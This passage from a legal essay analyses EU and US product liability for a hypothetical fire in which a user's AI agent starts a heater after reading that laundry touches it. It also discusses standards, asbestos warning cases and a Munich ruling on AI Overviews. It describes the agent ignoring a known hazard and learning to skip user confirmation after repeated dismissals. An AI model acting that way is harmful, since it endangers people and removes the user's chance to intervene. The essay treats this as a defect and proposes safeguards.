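Article 7(2)(d) requires the court to consider how other products can foreseeably affect the product, including products connected to it. Recital 32 gives a smart home as an example. For the heater, the agent is one of those other products. The heater's maker may therefore need to design it to handle bad commands from agents, even if the maker never consented to their connection. The maker's consent matters only when the neighbour wants the maker to pay for a defect in the agent.

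Whether the maker should have expected agents depends on when it sold the device. A company that sold a connected heater in 2020 could reasonably have planned only for voice commands and timers. By late 2026, a major platform was admitting outside agents and hobbyists were already connecting them to their homes, so a company selling a heater then would find it much harder to argue that such a plan was reasonable.

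The wording fits the agent less well, because the danger comes from the agent's effect on the heater, not the heater's effect on the agent. This argument would help the deployer little, because Article 7 covers all the circumstances and operating heaters is an obvious use for a home agent. The deployer should also expect some users to own old heaters with no timer.

Article 7(2)(c) of the European Union's Directive covers a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after its sale. For example, after a user dismisses five confirmation messages, an agent might save a note that this user dislikes questions, then start the heater without asking. Nobody at the deployer wrote that rule, but the deployer sold an agent that could create it. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.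 An agent can also gain a new feature when a user connects it to a platform months after buying it.

Recital 32 also describes a legitimate expectation that companies design their software and algorithms to prevent hazardous behaviour. This standard is demanding for a language model, since no developer can list in advance everything the model might do. But it doesn't require the developer to predict each mistake, because the deployer's own code can stop a dangerous command whatever caused the model to produce it.

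### What a safer agent would have done

Asking the user "Start the heater?" might not have prevented the fire. The user was out, wanted a warm flat, and had perhaps forgotten the drying rack, so they would probably have said yes. The neighbour's expert should therefore propose a confirmation message that includes the known hazard, in this case that the camera showed a rack against the heater. If the deployer's agent already asks for confirmation before every action, the expert should also check whether users still read the messages.

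The stronger criticism is that the agent had already read the camera summary, and its software could have checked that summary against a short list of conditions before any heating command. For example, the deployer could have a second model answer one question, "Is anything touching or covering this heater?", and block the command unless the answer is no. If test runs show that the check prevents most dangerous starts and seldom blocks safe ones, the neighbour has a reasonable alternative design.

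Such a check works only if the agent has the information it needs. Without a camera, the agent might have to ask the user before every start or rely on the heater's own protections. The law doesn't necessarily require a deployer to install cameras in people's homes.

The deployer could also have limited the agent's permissions. The agent needed to use the heater, but probably didn't need full power for four hours to warm a flat by six. The deployer's code could have capped the power and running time, required a new decision after 30 minutes, or delayed the start until five if an hour was enough. These limits would have helped even if the model had misunderstood the camera summary, although a short run at full power can still start a fire.

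### What a safer heater would have done

The heater had no information from the camera, so its maker had to rely on other safeguards. Each would have affected this fire differently.

| Safeguard in the heater | Effect on the fire | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Switches off after an hour | None if the laundry caught fire sooner | Long heating from a single command |
| Needs someone to press a button on the heater before it accepts remote starts | The user would probably have noticed the rack, if it was already there | The option of deciding after leaving home |
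| Starts only when someone is at home | Would have prevented it | Coming home to a warm flat |
| Refuses full power from a remote command | Might have kept the laundry from catching fire | Fast heating |
| Cuts the power when something covers it | Would probably have prevented it | Little apart from a higher price |

A limit inside the heater also works without an internet connection. If the agent plans to switch the heater off at three but the connection fails at half past two, the agent can't switch it off. Under recital 17, a product that relies on internet access and doesn't stay safe when the connection fails can be defective.

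Safety standards help show which of these safeguards a maker should have considered. The main international standard for household appliances is IEC 60335-1, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). An amendment, *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2006), added rules on remote operation, which it defines as control by a command that someone can give out of sight of the appliance. A command from an agent fits this definition, although the IEC wrote it long before such agents existed.

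Four of the rules are relevant here:

- The appliance must have a visible, accessible switch that stops it.
- Someone must set how long it will run before it can start remotely.
- Its own controls must take priority over remote ones.
- Someone must set a control on the appliance to remote mode, and the appliance must show that it is in that mode.

A heater that accepts remote starts with no time limit may break the second rule, but every rule except the priority rule has exceptions for appliances that can run without creating a hazard. The amendment gives fans, refrigerators and storage water heaters as examples of appliances that can safely run continuously, and ovens as an example of one that needs a set duration. It doesn't put room heaters in either group.

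TUV NORD Baltik's *Test Report LVS EN 60335-2-30 (IEC 60335-2-30)* (2022) covers a 700-watt glass room heater that people can control by phone. The laboratory marked the rule on setting a duration "not applicable" and passed the heater as safe to operate continuously, automatically and remotely. So a heater with no time limit can comply with the European version of the standard.

The laboratory based its confidence on its test results. It covered half of the heater with felt strips, then the other half, and finally the whole heater. The standard allows the felt to get up to 150 degrees Celsius hotter than its surroundings, or 175 degrees during the first hour. The heater's temperature sensors kept the felt within these limits. When the testers pushed the heater over, another sensor cut the power.

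If the heater in the fire had passed the covering test, its maker would have to explain how laundry caught fire when no part had failed. The rack may have trapped heat in a way the felt strips didn't, or the heater may have been a type exempt from the test, such as a portable fan heater or a radiant heater with visibly glowing bars.

For most glowing heaters, the standard instead bans built-in thermostats, timers and similar devices that switch on the heating elements automatically. The instructions must also warn against using outside devices to switch them on automatically, because of the fire risk. If the heater had glowing bars, the neighbour could argue that a remote start created the danger the ban is meant to prevent. The maker would reply that a command from an agent isn't a built-in timer, but that would be a weak answer to a safety claim. The neighbour should therefore ask for the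 heater's test report and check how the laboratory dealt with each of these rules.

The current edition of the general standard, the IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2025), also has an annex, Annex U, for appliances that communicate over public networks. According to *IEC 60335-1, Ed. 6, Annex U*, a guide from the testing company UL Solutions, an appliance's safe operation must not depend on remote communication. Remote users must identify themselves and prove they have permission, and the appliance's software must handle corrupted or incomplete messages.

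Most of Annex U wouldn't have helped in the heater fire, because the user had authorised the agent and the command arrived intact. The rule that safety must not depend on remote communication helps the neighbour more, because it weakens the case of a maker that left all the safety checks to the agent. But Annex U doesn't apply to every connected appliance. UL Solutions also explains that the new edition works only with a matching standard for the type of appliance, so older editions may remain in use.

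In the United States, makers of portable heaters use a standard called UL 1278. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice* (2018) reports a supplement on connected heaters that took effect on 1 March 2019. Dyson interpreted it strictly. *Heating control in the App* (Stuart, 2021), a post by the manager of Dyson's online community, says that because of UL 1278, American owners of Dyson's connected heaters have to control the heating with the physical remote instead of the app.

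Dyson's decision shows that a company can sell a connected heater without remote heating over the internet, but not that every other company must, because losing that feature counts as a burden in the risk-utility test. The neighbour could still use the decision as evidence that remote heating was a known hazard. In *7 Highly Effective Portable Heater Safety Habits*, the CPSC, the American consumer product safety regulator, tells people never to leave a heater running unattended and to keep it three feet from clothes. A feature that starts the heater while its owner is out makes it easy to ignore that advice.

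Compliance with a standard is good evidence for a maker but usually not a complete defence, since standards are often minimums and change slowly. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice* (2025) reports that UL 1278 will require most movable heaters to have a switch that cuts the power when they tip over, but only from 12 December 2028. TUV NORD Baltik had already tested a heater with an overturn sensor in 2022. A tip-over switch wouldn't have stopped this fire, but the neighbour could use the example to show that useful safety features exist well before a standard requires them.

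The Directive exempts a company whose product is defective because it complied with legal requirements. To qualify, the maker would have to show that the law required the dangerous feature, but no rule required the maker to allow unlimited remote starts.

### European safety and cybersecurity rules

Two newer European laws can affect what a court expects of the products. The first is the General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), which has applied since 13 December 2024, according to the European Commission. Electrical appliances also have their own safety rules, and EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/988/EU* explains that the regulation applies to such products only for aspects those rules don't cover. A heater's response to an outside agent might be one such aspect.

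According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *European regulation 2023/988 and product safety assessment standards*, the regulation covers both the effects of other products on the product and its effects on them. The regulation's factor therefore fits the agent better than the corresponding one in the Directive. Eduverse's *The general safety requirement and its assessment* reproduces further factors from Article 6, including cybersecurity features and a product's learning functions. It also reproduces a limit that helps companies, under which a product isn't considered dangerous merely because a safer one exists.

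The Cyber Resilience Act sets cybersecurity rules for products with digital elements, which include connected devices and software. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11 2026* (2026) notes that this duty also covers products already on the market. The law firm expects authorities to look to the Commission's non-binding guidance of 27 July.

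A court must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements under Article 7, and a breach of a mandatory safety rule can lead it to presume a defect. But nobody broke into the system in the heater fire. An agent could comply fully with the Cyber Resilience Act and still send the command that heated the laundry. The act would matter much more if an outsider had exploited a security flaw to send that command.

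### One mistake or the overall record

If the deployer proves that its agent causes fewer fires than people do, is the agent still defective because a careful person would have avoided this fire? Lawyers have debated a similar question about self-driving cars for years.

One answer is to judge the mistake itself by asking whether a careful person would have made it. Preventing fires elsewhere does not help the neighbour, who lost a home because the agent ignored an obvious danger. The test is also easy to apply, since jurors don't need statistics to decide what a careful person would have done. But people and software make different mistakes. An agent might never forget to switch the heater off, yet misread a sentence that a child would understand. If its maker had to pay for every such error and got no credit for the fires the agent prevented, it might withdraw a product that makes homes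 safer.

The other answer is to compare the agent's overall record with that of a feasible alternative. An invented example shows how the choice affects the result. Suppose people using an app, the deployer's agent, and the same agent with an added check for obstructions each start heaters ten million times.

| Who starts the heater | Fires after ignoring a known obstruction | Other fires | Total fires |
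|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People using an app | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| The agent as sold | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| The agent with an obstruction check | 1 | 4 | 5 |

If a court compares the agent with people, the agent is not defective, because it causes 12 fires and they cause 20. If the court asks whether a careful person would have avoided the mistake, the agent is defective in the eight cases where it ignored a known obstruction. If the court compares it with the safer agent, it is probably defective too, because the check would prevent seven fires.

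The last result depends on the cost of the check. If each fire causes a loss of 200,000, preventing seven saves 1.4 million, or 0.14 per start. If the improved agent sends a question before one in every 1,000 starts, it sends 10,000 questions, and each prevents an average loss of 140. The agent as sold therefore fails the risk-utility test unless a question costs the user and the deployer more than 140.

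The alternative can also create risks. If the questions annoyed half of the users enough to send them back to the app, there would be 12.5 fires on average, slightly more than before. But one question per 1,000 starts is unlikely to drive away that many users.

In 2017 the law professor Mark Geistfeld proposed a version of the overall approach for self-driving cars. He would accept a car's driving as reasonably safe if testing showed the car to be at least twice as safe as conventional cars. By that standard the agent could cause no more than ten fires, so the agent with the check would pass and the agent the deployer sold would fail.

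The main weakness of comparing overall records is that there is too little data. Fires are rare, and even ten million starts might not be enough. If one agent causes 12 fires and another causes 5, the difference is 7, with a standard deviation from chance alone of about √(12 + 5), or 4.1. The difference is only about 1.7 standard deviations, less than the 1.96 that statisticians usually require. A neighbour with one burnt flat couldn't collect this evidence. Repeated test runs of the same dangerous situation are cheaper, but they don't show how often that situation occurs in real homes.

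The Directive doesn't settle the dispute. Under recital 32, software is expected to prevent hazardous behaviour, which favours judging the mistake. The deployer could answer that Article 7 concerns the safety of the product as a whole, and that the public isn't entitled to expect perfection. In America, the consumer-expectation test is closer to judging the mistake, while the risk-utility test requires a comparison with another design.

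The comparison with people seems the least useful of the three. The deployer controls the agent's design, so the court should ask how the deployer could have improved it. On the figures above, the agent is defective whether the court judges the mistake itself or compares the agent with the safer design.

If no workable check existed, the choice of legal test would change the result. In a state that uses the risk-utility test, the neighbour would probably lose the product claim, because there would be no reasonable alternative design. A European court could still find that an agent that ignores known fire hazards isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect.

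### Defects that appear later or that nobody could find

Under Article 11, a company can escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when the product reached the market. This protects the maker of a kettle that a repair shop later damages. The defence is much less useful for software, because Article 11(2) removes it when the defect comes from software, an update or a related service within the manufacturer's control. If the deployer switches to a cheaper model in June and the new model starts the fire in November, the deployer can't escape liability by showing that the agent was safe when the user bought it.

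The heater's maker would argue that its heater was safe until AI agents came into use. The neighbour would answer that the heater never had a time limit, so any defect existed from the start. The dispute is over which year's expectations the court should apply. Under Article 7(2)(e), if the maker keeps control of the product after selling it, the court considers the moment when that control ended. A maker that could still update the heater in 2027 may therefore have to meet the expectations of 2027, when agents were common enough to plan for. If the heater couldn't receive updates, the court would apply the expectations at the date of sale, which gives makers an incentive to sell heaters that can't be updated.

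The maker also loses the defence if the defect is a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety". Recital 51 discusses this mainly in connection with cybersecurity, so the maker could argue that the exception doesn't cover a missing time limit. But Article 11 isn't restricted to cybersecurity, and a recital can't easily narrow a clear article. The Directive doesn't create a general duty to issue updates, though a maker that doesn't issue a necessary one may have to pay for the resulting damage. If it issues the update but the owner doesn't install it, recital 51 protects the maker.

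A company also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This is judged by the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, rather than what the company itself knew. If the product stays within the manufacturer's control after the sale, knowledge that becomes accessible during that period also counts. Article 18 allows member states to exclude this defence for certain products.

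Nobody can predict everything a language model will do, but that is probably not a sufficient defence for the deployer. If the agent starts a blocked heater in 60 of 100 test runs, an ordinary test would have revealed the defect. If it does so once in a million runs, and only after an unusual sequence of messages, the defence is more realistic. The neighbour would still argue that researchers already knew agents can ignore information they are given, and that a simple check in ordinary code could have protected against undiscovered errors.

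American law has no single equivalent of the Article 11 defense, which requires the company to prove that the defect was undiscoverable. American courts usually consider the state of knowledge when they decide whether the risk was foreseeable and whether an alternative design was available at the time of sale. The claimant may therefore have to show what the company could have known.

### When the model's developer can blame the agent's design

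The developer sells a component. Under Article 11(1)(f), the maker of a defective component isn't liable if it proves that the finished product's defect came from that product's design or from instructions that the product's maker gave the component's maker. If the deployer had asked the developer to train a version of the model that asked users fewer questions, the developer could rely on that request.

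If an instruction to check for obstructions prevented most of the dangerous starts, as in the test runs imagined earlier, the developer would blame the deployer for leaving it out. The neighbour could answer by testing other models in the same agent. If those models started the heater in only two or three of 100 runs without any special instruction, the fault would seem to lie at least partly in the original model, though the comparison wouldn't prove a defect by itself.

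In America, section 5 of the Restatement of 1998 gives two grounds for holding a component's supplier liable: the component was defective, or the supplier substantially participated in building it into a product that became defective as a result. The court in *Garcia* considered the same two grounds for Google.

The rule protects companies whose components have many uses. The maker of an ordinary electrical switch can't inspect every heater that contains one, and shouldn't be liable because a heater has no timer. The developer would compare its model to the switch, but the model chose when to turn on the heater, which a switch doesn't do. The neighbour could reasonably argue that a model is itself defective if it proposes dangerous actions despite clear warnings, although the developer could reply that it sold a general model and left the safety of heating commands to the deployer.

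The official comments to section 5 say that technical advice about a component isn't, by itself, substantial participation, so a developer that publishes a guide to building agents probably isn't liable on this ground. A developer whose engineers helped design the heating feature and decided that it needed no confirmation could be liable, even if the model itself had no defect.

The Directive has no separate rule for a component maker that helps to design the finished product. The neighbour might argue that the developer's engineers helped to develop the agent, which would make the developer a manufacturer of the whole product. Otherwise the neighbour has to prove that the model was defective, and the developer then has to prove that the agent's design was to blame. In America, the neighbour has to prove either that the model was defective or that the developer helped to design the agent.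 The developer is therefore more likely to be liable in Europe if the test runs don't show whether the model or its instructions caused the dangerous start.

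## Who had to warn whom, and about what

Even a well-designed product can have a warning defect if its maker explains the remaining risks badly. The heater's manual contained the obvious warnings, but the neighbour would complain that nobody warned the user an agent could start the heater just after reading that laundry was touching it.

That danger arose only when the user connected two companies' products. American courts have disagreed for years about whether a company must warn of such dangers, mostly in lawsuits over asbestos on warships.

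### Valves, pumps and other companies' asbestos

Patrick O'Neil served on the aircraft carrier USS Oriskany from 1965 to 1967 and supervised the men who repaired equipment in its engine and boiler rooms. To reach a valve or pump, they had to tear off asbestos insulation. They also replaced asbestos gaskets and packing, which seal the equipment against leaks. O'Neil breathed in the dust. Nearly 40 years later he developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, and he died at 62.

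O'Neil's family sued Crane, which had made valves for the ship, and Warren, which had made pumps. The family lost in the California Supreme Court in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012). Both companies had delivered equipment containing asbestos parts, but at least 20 years before O'Neil came aboard, and the Navy had long since replaced those parts with other companies' products. Other companies had also made the insulation. The Navy's specifications called for asbestos, and the family had no evidence that the valves and pumps needed it to work.

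The court held that a manufacturer isn't liable for harm from another company's product, in strict liability or negligence, unless one of two things is true:

- its own product contributed substantially to the harm; or
- it participated substantially in creating a harmful combined use of the products.

Two earlier cases show the limits the court placed on the duty to warn. In one, a stove maker had no duty to warn about gas leaking from tubing attached to its stove, even though the stove's flame set off the explosion. In the other, makers of power tools could be liable for not warning about toxic dust from other companies' grinding discs, because the tools had no function without the discs and the tools' action released the dust. The court reasoned that if companies had to warn about every foreseeable combination of products, match makers would have to warn about dynamite, and users would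 get too many warnings.

The court left open what should happen when a product needs a dangerous part to work. New York's highest court answered that question four years later, in a case against the same valve maker. Judge Abdus-Salaam wrote the opinion in *Matter of New York City Asbestos Litig* (2016), which lawyers usually call *Dummitt*.

Ronald Dummitt, a Navy boiler technician from 1960 to 1977, regularly changed the gaskets and packing on Crane's valves. He too died of mesothelioma. Other companies had made the asbestos parts he handled, but his lawyers had much better evidence of Crane's involvement. Crane had specified asbestos seals in its drawings, shipped valves with asbestos gaskets, sold an asbestos sheet called Cranite for making replacements, and helped the Navy revise a manual that told sailors to fit asbestos gaskets. Crane admitted that its executives knew of the danger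 by the early 1970s, but it gave no warning until at least 1980.

The jury found Crane 99 per cent liable and awarded $32 million, which the parties later agreed to reduce to $8 million. The court decided this case together with one brought by the widow of Gerald Suttner, a pipe fitter at a General Motors engine plant. The jury in that case awarded $3 million and found Crane 4 per cent liable.

Abdus-Salaam upheld both verdicts. Under the New York rule, a manufacturer must warn about the dangers of a known and foreseeable combination of its product with another company's if its own product needs the other to work as intended, as a matter of "design, mechanics or economic necessity". Economic necessity covers the only part the average buyer can reasonably afford. The existence of a cheaper, more dangerous option isn't enough. Judge Garcia agreed with the result but thought the test too broad,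 and would have relied on Crane's active promotion of asbestos.

In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court considered pumps, blowers and turbines that manufacturers had often delivered to the Navy as "bare metal", meaning without asbestos, which the Navy added later. Two veterans, Kenneth McAfee and John DeVries, developed cancer and, with their wives, sued the equipment makers. The companies that had made the asbestos were bankrupt and the Navy was apparently immune, so there were no other realistic defendants.

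The justices considered three rules. Under the broadest, which the appeals court had applied, a manufacturer may be liable whenever it could foresee the combination. Under the narrowest, the "bare-metal defence", a manufacturer never has to answer for a part that it didn't make, sell or install. By six votes to three, the court chose a rule between them. A manufacturer must warn if:

1. its product requires the other part;
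2. it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous for its intended uses; and
3. it has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger.

A product "requires" a part if the product would be useless without the part, or if its maker tells buyers to add it. The court told the trial judge to apply this test, without holding the manufacturers liable. It also limited the rule to maritime law, where courts have traditionally shown special concern for sailors. A court hearing a case about a house fire could follow the reasoning but wouldn't have to.

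In dissent, Justice Gorsuch argued that each manufacturer should warn only about its own product, because it knows that product best. He asked whether a company that sells hot dog buns would have to warn about processed meat. He also asked whether a manufacturer can stay silent if it reasonably expects the other manufacturer to give the warning, a question the majority didn't answer.

### What the heater's maker and the deployer had to explain

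Under all of these rules, a company remains responsible for warning about its own product. The heater can be started remotely and can set laundry on fire, so its maker needed to tell users to have someone check the space around it before each remote start, whether the command came from an agent or from the maker's own app.

The deployer had to warn about its agent. Most people know that laundry can catch fire on a heater, but they are much less likely to know that an agent can read about the laundry and start the heater anyway. This danger comes from the agent itself, so the neighbour doesn't need the asbestos cases to argue that the deployer should have disclosed it.

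The asbestos cases matter if the neighbour argues that either company should have warned about the other's product. The heater's maker could have warned that agents can overlook hazards, and the deployer could have told users not to connect portable heaters.

| Rule | Must the heater's maker warn about agents? | Must the deployer warn about heaters? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability alone, which all three courts rejected | Yes, if it could expect agents to connect | Yes |
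| California, *O'Neil* | Arguably, because the heater's own heat started the fire | Probably, because the agent's command switched the heater on |
| New York, *Dummitt* | No, because the heater works without an agent | Probably, if a court looks only at the heating feature |
| Maritime law, *DeVries* | No, for the same reason | As in New York, but only if users wouldn't realise the danger |

The heater's maker is in a strong position in New York because anyone can press the button on the heater. That would change if the heater had no buttons and worked only through outside software. Even then, the maker could argue that the heater needed some kind of controller, but not specifically an AI agent.

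California's rule usually favours manufacturers, but it may be worse for the heater's maker. The California court looks at where the harm came from, and here the heat came from the heater. The maker would compare itself to the stove maker, whose flame only ignited someone else's gas. But the gas tubing in that case was faulty, and here nothing was wrong with the laundry. The neighbour's comparison with the power tools is also imperfect, because a heater can run for years without harming anyone.

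The deployer would say that its agent also books flights and answers emails, so it doesn't need a heater to function. The neighbour has a good reply, based on Abdus-Salaam's reasoning. Crane's valves could have worked in other systems without asbestos, but the court judged them in the hot, high-pressure steam pipes the Navy had bought them for. A court could likewise judge the agent by its heating feature, which does nothing without a device that produces heat. The deployer's better argument is that the feature could work with a central heating thermostat instead, which can't set fire to a drying rack. The New York rule would then apply to a portable heater only if such a heater was the only practical way for typical users to heat their homes.

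These tests also depend on which company is best placed to give the warning. The U.S. Supreme Court thought this was often the maker of the main product, because a parts maker may know only that its part could be used in many different products. The model's developer is in a fairly similar position to that parts maker. But nobody sold the agent and the heater as a single product, since the user combined them at home. The deployer comes closest to knowing the whole combination, because its software can list the connected devices and receives the user's request.

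Abdus-Salaam's other reason for putting the duty on Crane was that people look at a durable valve for years but quickly throw away a gasket's packaging. The durable product here is the heater, which suggests a warning label on its casing, but someone who controls the heater through an agent may not look at the casing for months.

### When software reads the manual

A warning normally works by changing what a person does. In the heater fire, the agent operated the heater and may never have had access to the manual. If the maker had sent the manual to the agent, would that have counted as a warning?

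The law imposes duties on people and companies, so the agent can't be the legal recipient of a warning. A court would have to ask whether the maker had warned the deployer or the user through the agent, and whether the maker could rely on them to act on the warning.

Under the learned-intermediary rule in American law, the maker of a prescription drug can usually warn the doctor instead of the patient, because the doctor understands the risks and decides whether the drug suits that patient. An AI agent also decides whether to use a product on someone's behalf, but the comparison with a doctor is weak because the agent has no medical licence or professional duty and cannot be sued for malpractice.

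The rule that California's Supreme Court adopted in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), another asbestos case, is a closer match. A supplier can meet its duty by warning its immediate buyer, or by selling to a buyer that it knows is, or should be, aware of the danger. Either way, it must actually and reasonably rely on that buyer to warn the product's users. The heater's maker could argue that it warned the platform and relied on the platform to pass the warning to deployers. But it would need evidence of that reliance, such as a contract requiring the platform to forward safety notices. The reliance would hardly be reasonable if the platform's format had no field for the warning.

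The evidence in *Dummitt* showed that Dummitt had also served as a liaison between officers and boiler room staff, and that he often received manufacturers' warnings and passed them on. Crane wanted an admiral to testify that, under the Navy's procurement rules, no warning from Crane would have reached him. The trial judge excluded the testimony, and Abdus-Salaam upheld the decision, because the admiral had started working on procurement only in 1988 and Crane hadn't shown that he knew the earlier practice. A heater maker that claims a platform would have blocked its warning should therefore find out how the platform worked on the day of the fire.

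The maker could also write its warnings for software. The description of the heater's "switch on" command might include fields for a maximum running time of 60 minutes, a minimum clear distance of one metre, and a requirement that someone check the room first. An agent could compare each field with the camera summary, which would make them more useful to it than a general instruction to take care.

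Such fields remain warnings as long as the agent can ignore them, as it can ignore the Model Context Protocol's risk labels. If the heater shuts itself off after 60 minutes, the limit is part of its design and works with any agent. A maker that can write "60 minutes" in a command description can probably also program the heater to stop then, so its machine-readable warning could become evidence that a safer design was feasible. But a heater without a suitable sensor can't measure the clear distance, so its maker has to leave that check to somebody else.

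A claimant normally has to prove that a warning would have prevented the harm. Warnings to software have one advantage in court, which is that this proof doesn't require guessing what a person would have done. Dummitt testified before his death that he would have worn a mask if warned. The trial judge also told the jury to presume that he would have obeyed a warning unless Crane showed otherwise, though the appeals court declined to decide whether that presumption was correct.

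Experts can test whether a warning would have changed what an agent did. Suppose the agent starts the heater in 60 of 100 runs without the maker's warning, but in only 6 of 100 when the warning is in the command description. The warning prevents (60 − 6) / 60, or 90 per cent, of the dangerous starts. That would easily meet the usual American standard of proof, "more likely than not". But the test is only reliable if the experts can still run the version of the agent that started the heater.

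### A warning shown once, when the accounts were linked

Companies often show a warning when a user connects an account. If the user links the heater to the agent in March, sees the message "AI can make mistakes, so please check your devices", and taps "Continue", the warning comes eight months before the November fire.

The message doesn't mention heaters or fire, and it doesn't explain what to check or when. Google's caution to developers about connecting agents has the same weakness. A better message would warn that the agent may start a heater without checking whether anything is touching it.

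Even a specific message in March may do little good in November. The user may have forgotten it, and the deployer may have changed the model since. A flatmate who hangs up the laundry may never have seen it. The message would help the deployer most against the user's own claim for 60,000, because the deployer can argue that the user knew the risk. It would help much less against the neighbour's claim for 140,000, because the neighbour never saw it and couldn't move the drying rack.

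New York's duty to warn also protects third parties whom a missing warning puts at foreseeable risk, so the neighbour can base a claim on the failure to warn the user. The neighbour would have to show that a proper warning would probably have led the user to move the rack, keep the agent away from the heater, or cancel the start.

Linking the accounts is still a good time for some warnings, because the user is paying attention to the connection and can easily refuse it. The platform also learns then that an agent can reach the heater, and it could tell the heater's maker. But a warning about that day's laundry has to be sent that day.

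### Warning people after the sale

When the heater's maker printed the manual, it may not have known that a platform would give outside agents access. In New York, a manufacturer must also warn about dangers it learns of after the sale, if they come from foreseeable uses. Other states' rules vary, and some recognise no general duty to warn after a sale.

The Restatement of 1998 gives a widely used version of the rule. A seller must warn after the sale if a reasonable person would do so, which depends on four conditions:

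1. The seller knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk.
2. It can identify the people who need the warning, and they probably don't know about the risk.
3. It can reach them, and they can act on what it tells them.
4. The risk is serious enough to justify the cost of the warning.

The second and third conditions used to protect makers of ordinary appliances. If someone paid cash for a heater in a shop, the maker did not know who owned it. A connected heater often has an owner's account and an app that can display a message, so the maker can find and warn the owner at almost no cost.

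In the 2022 article *The Coming Connected-Products Liability Revolution*, the American lawyer Peck argues that manufacturers should have greater duties when their products stay connected to them. Peck describes such a product as never fully leaving its maker's hands, since it keeps sending data back and receiving updates. The maker learns of dangers through the connection and can deal with them relatively easily. Peck suggests that courts may come to expect warnings at specific times instead of standard disclaimers.

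Peck gives the example of Hurricane Dorian in 2019, when Tesla temporarily removed a software limit on the range of some of its cars so that owners could escape the storm. He thinks a driver who ran out of power in a later disaster might argue that Tesla had a duty to remove the limit again. He also describes a driverless John Deere tractor that stops and alerts the farmer when it meets a problem it can't solve. A heating agent that found a blocked heater could do much the same.

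Peck is mostly predicting how the law will change, and courts don't have to go as far as he would like. Being able to help someone doesn't normally create a duty to do so. If every connection created a duty to watch for new dangers, a small heater company might have to follow the release notes of every AI agent, which is close to the burden the California court refused to impose in *O'Neil*. His argument is much stronger when a company already knows about a specific danger. He suggests that a manufacturer may be liable if it discovers a security hole and neither fixes it nor warns its customers.

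In the heater fire, the maker's duty would therefore depend on what it had learned. If the platform had told the maker in September that outside agents could now start its heaters, the maker could have messaged every owner that week. If its own records also showed heaters starting at full power in empty homes, it would have had a stronger reason to warn them. The deployer is in a similar position, because it may receive complaints from thousands of homes while each user knows only about their own.

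In 1986, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a Honda motorcycle that had become unstable with another company's fairing. It held that a manufacturer's duty under fault law to monitor its products can extend to other companies' accessories, so the manufacturer may have to warn customers about a dangerous combination. The duty is strongest for accessories that the product needs, that its maker recommends, or that its design makes possible, for example by including brackets for them. A German court might see a heater's remote interface as the digital equivalent of such a bracket. The heater's maker could then have a duty to warn in Germany even if the Directive's consent test didn't make it liable for the agent's defects.

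### When a warning is not enough

The European Union's Directive limits how far companies can solve these problems by writing longer warnings. Under recital 31, a court should consider how a company presented its product, but a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company can't avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect.

If the public is entitled to expect a time limit on remote starts, the heater is defective without one, even if the manual clearly forbids leaving it unattended. Likewise, the deployer can't make an agent safe by warning in its terms of use that the agent may ignore fire hazards. Warnings matter more for dangers that good design can't remove. For example, a heater has to get hot, so its maker has to tell people to keep curtains away from it.

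Many American states reach a similar result. According to the official comments to the Restatement of 1998, a company should choose a reasonable safer design over a warning that would leave a significant risk. The Texas Supreme Court followed this approach in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic had ignored a label showing an exploding tyre and tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a slightly larger wheel. The tyre exploded, and he won because the manufacturer could have used a safer design.

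An older comment in the 1965 Restatement helps companies more. Under it, a seller that gives a warning may assume that people will read and follow it, and a product that is safe when they do is not defective. The heater's maker would rely on this comment wherever courts still accept it. The neighbour would answer that nobody could follow the manual and also use the remote start as the maker designed it.

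### Google's argument that users can check

Companies that sell AI systems often warn that the output may be wrong and that users should check it. On 28 May 2026, a German court rejected such a warning as a defence in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results (LG München I, 2026).

A Munich publishing group complained that a search for its name with the German word for "scam" had produced a summary linking it to fraud and subscription traps. The group said the summary had confused it with unrelated companies. It sent Google a formal complaint on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints at that address and referred the group to an online form. After the group used the form, Google asked for more information on 24 February.

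Google argued that it only displayed information from other websites and, as a search engine, should be liable only after being notified of an obvious violation. At the hearing, it added that informed users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The court responded by applying a doctrine from German press law about casual readers. DW reports that the judges regarded the summary as a self-contained statement that gave readers no sign it might be unreliable. The page did have an "AI" label and a menu with further information, but users had to click on three dots to open it.

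The court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed statements. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the court treated the summary as Google's own content because Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms. Google was still responsible even though users could check the sources.

The ruling is a limited guide to the heater fire because it concerned false statements about a business, not a device that caused physical damage. The court issued an interim injunction under the law protecting a company's reputation, so it awarded no damages and didn't apply product liability law. Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management. Vetrugno thinks several German courts are converging on the same principle, but the law firm SKW Schwarz finds that the Munich court and a second court took different approaches.

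Even so, Google's defence was stronger than the deployer's would be, because someone who reads a summary can open the links before believing it. The heating agent's user was out, and nobody asked them before the heater started, so they had nothing to check until it was running. Neither the publishers in Google's case nor the neighbour in the heater case could control whether the user checked.

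## Careless users, foreseeable misuse and attackers

Even a company that gave poor warnings can argue that the user caused the accident. In the heater fire, the deployer and the heater's maker would point out that the user left a drying rack against the heater even though the manual forbade covering it.

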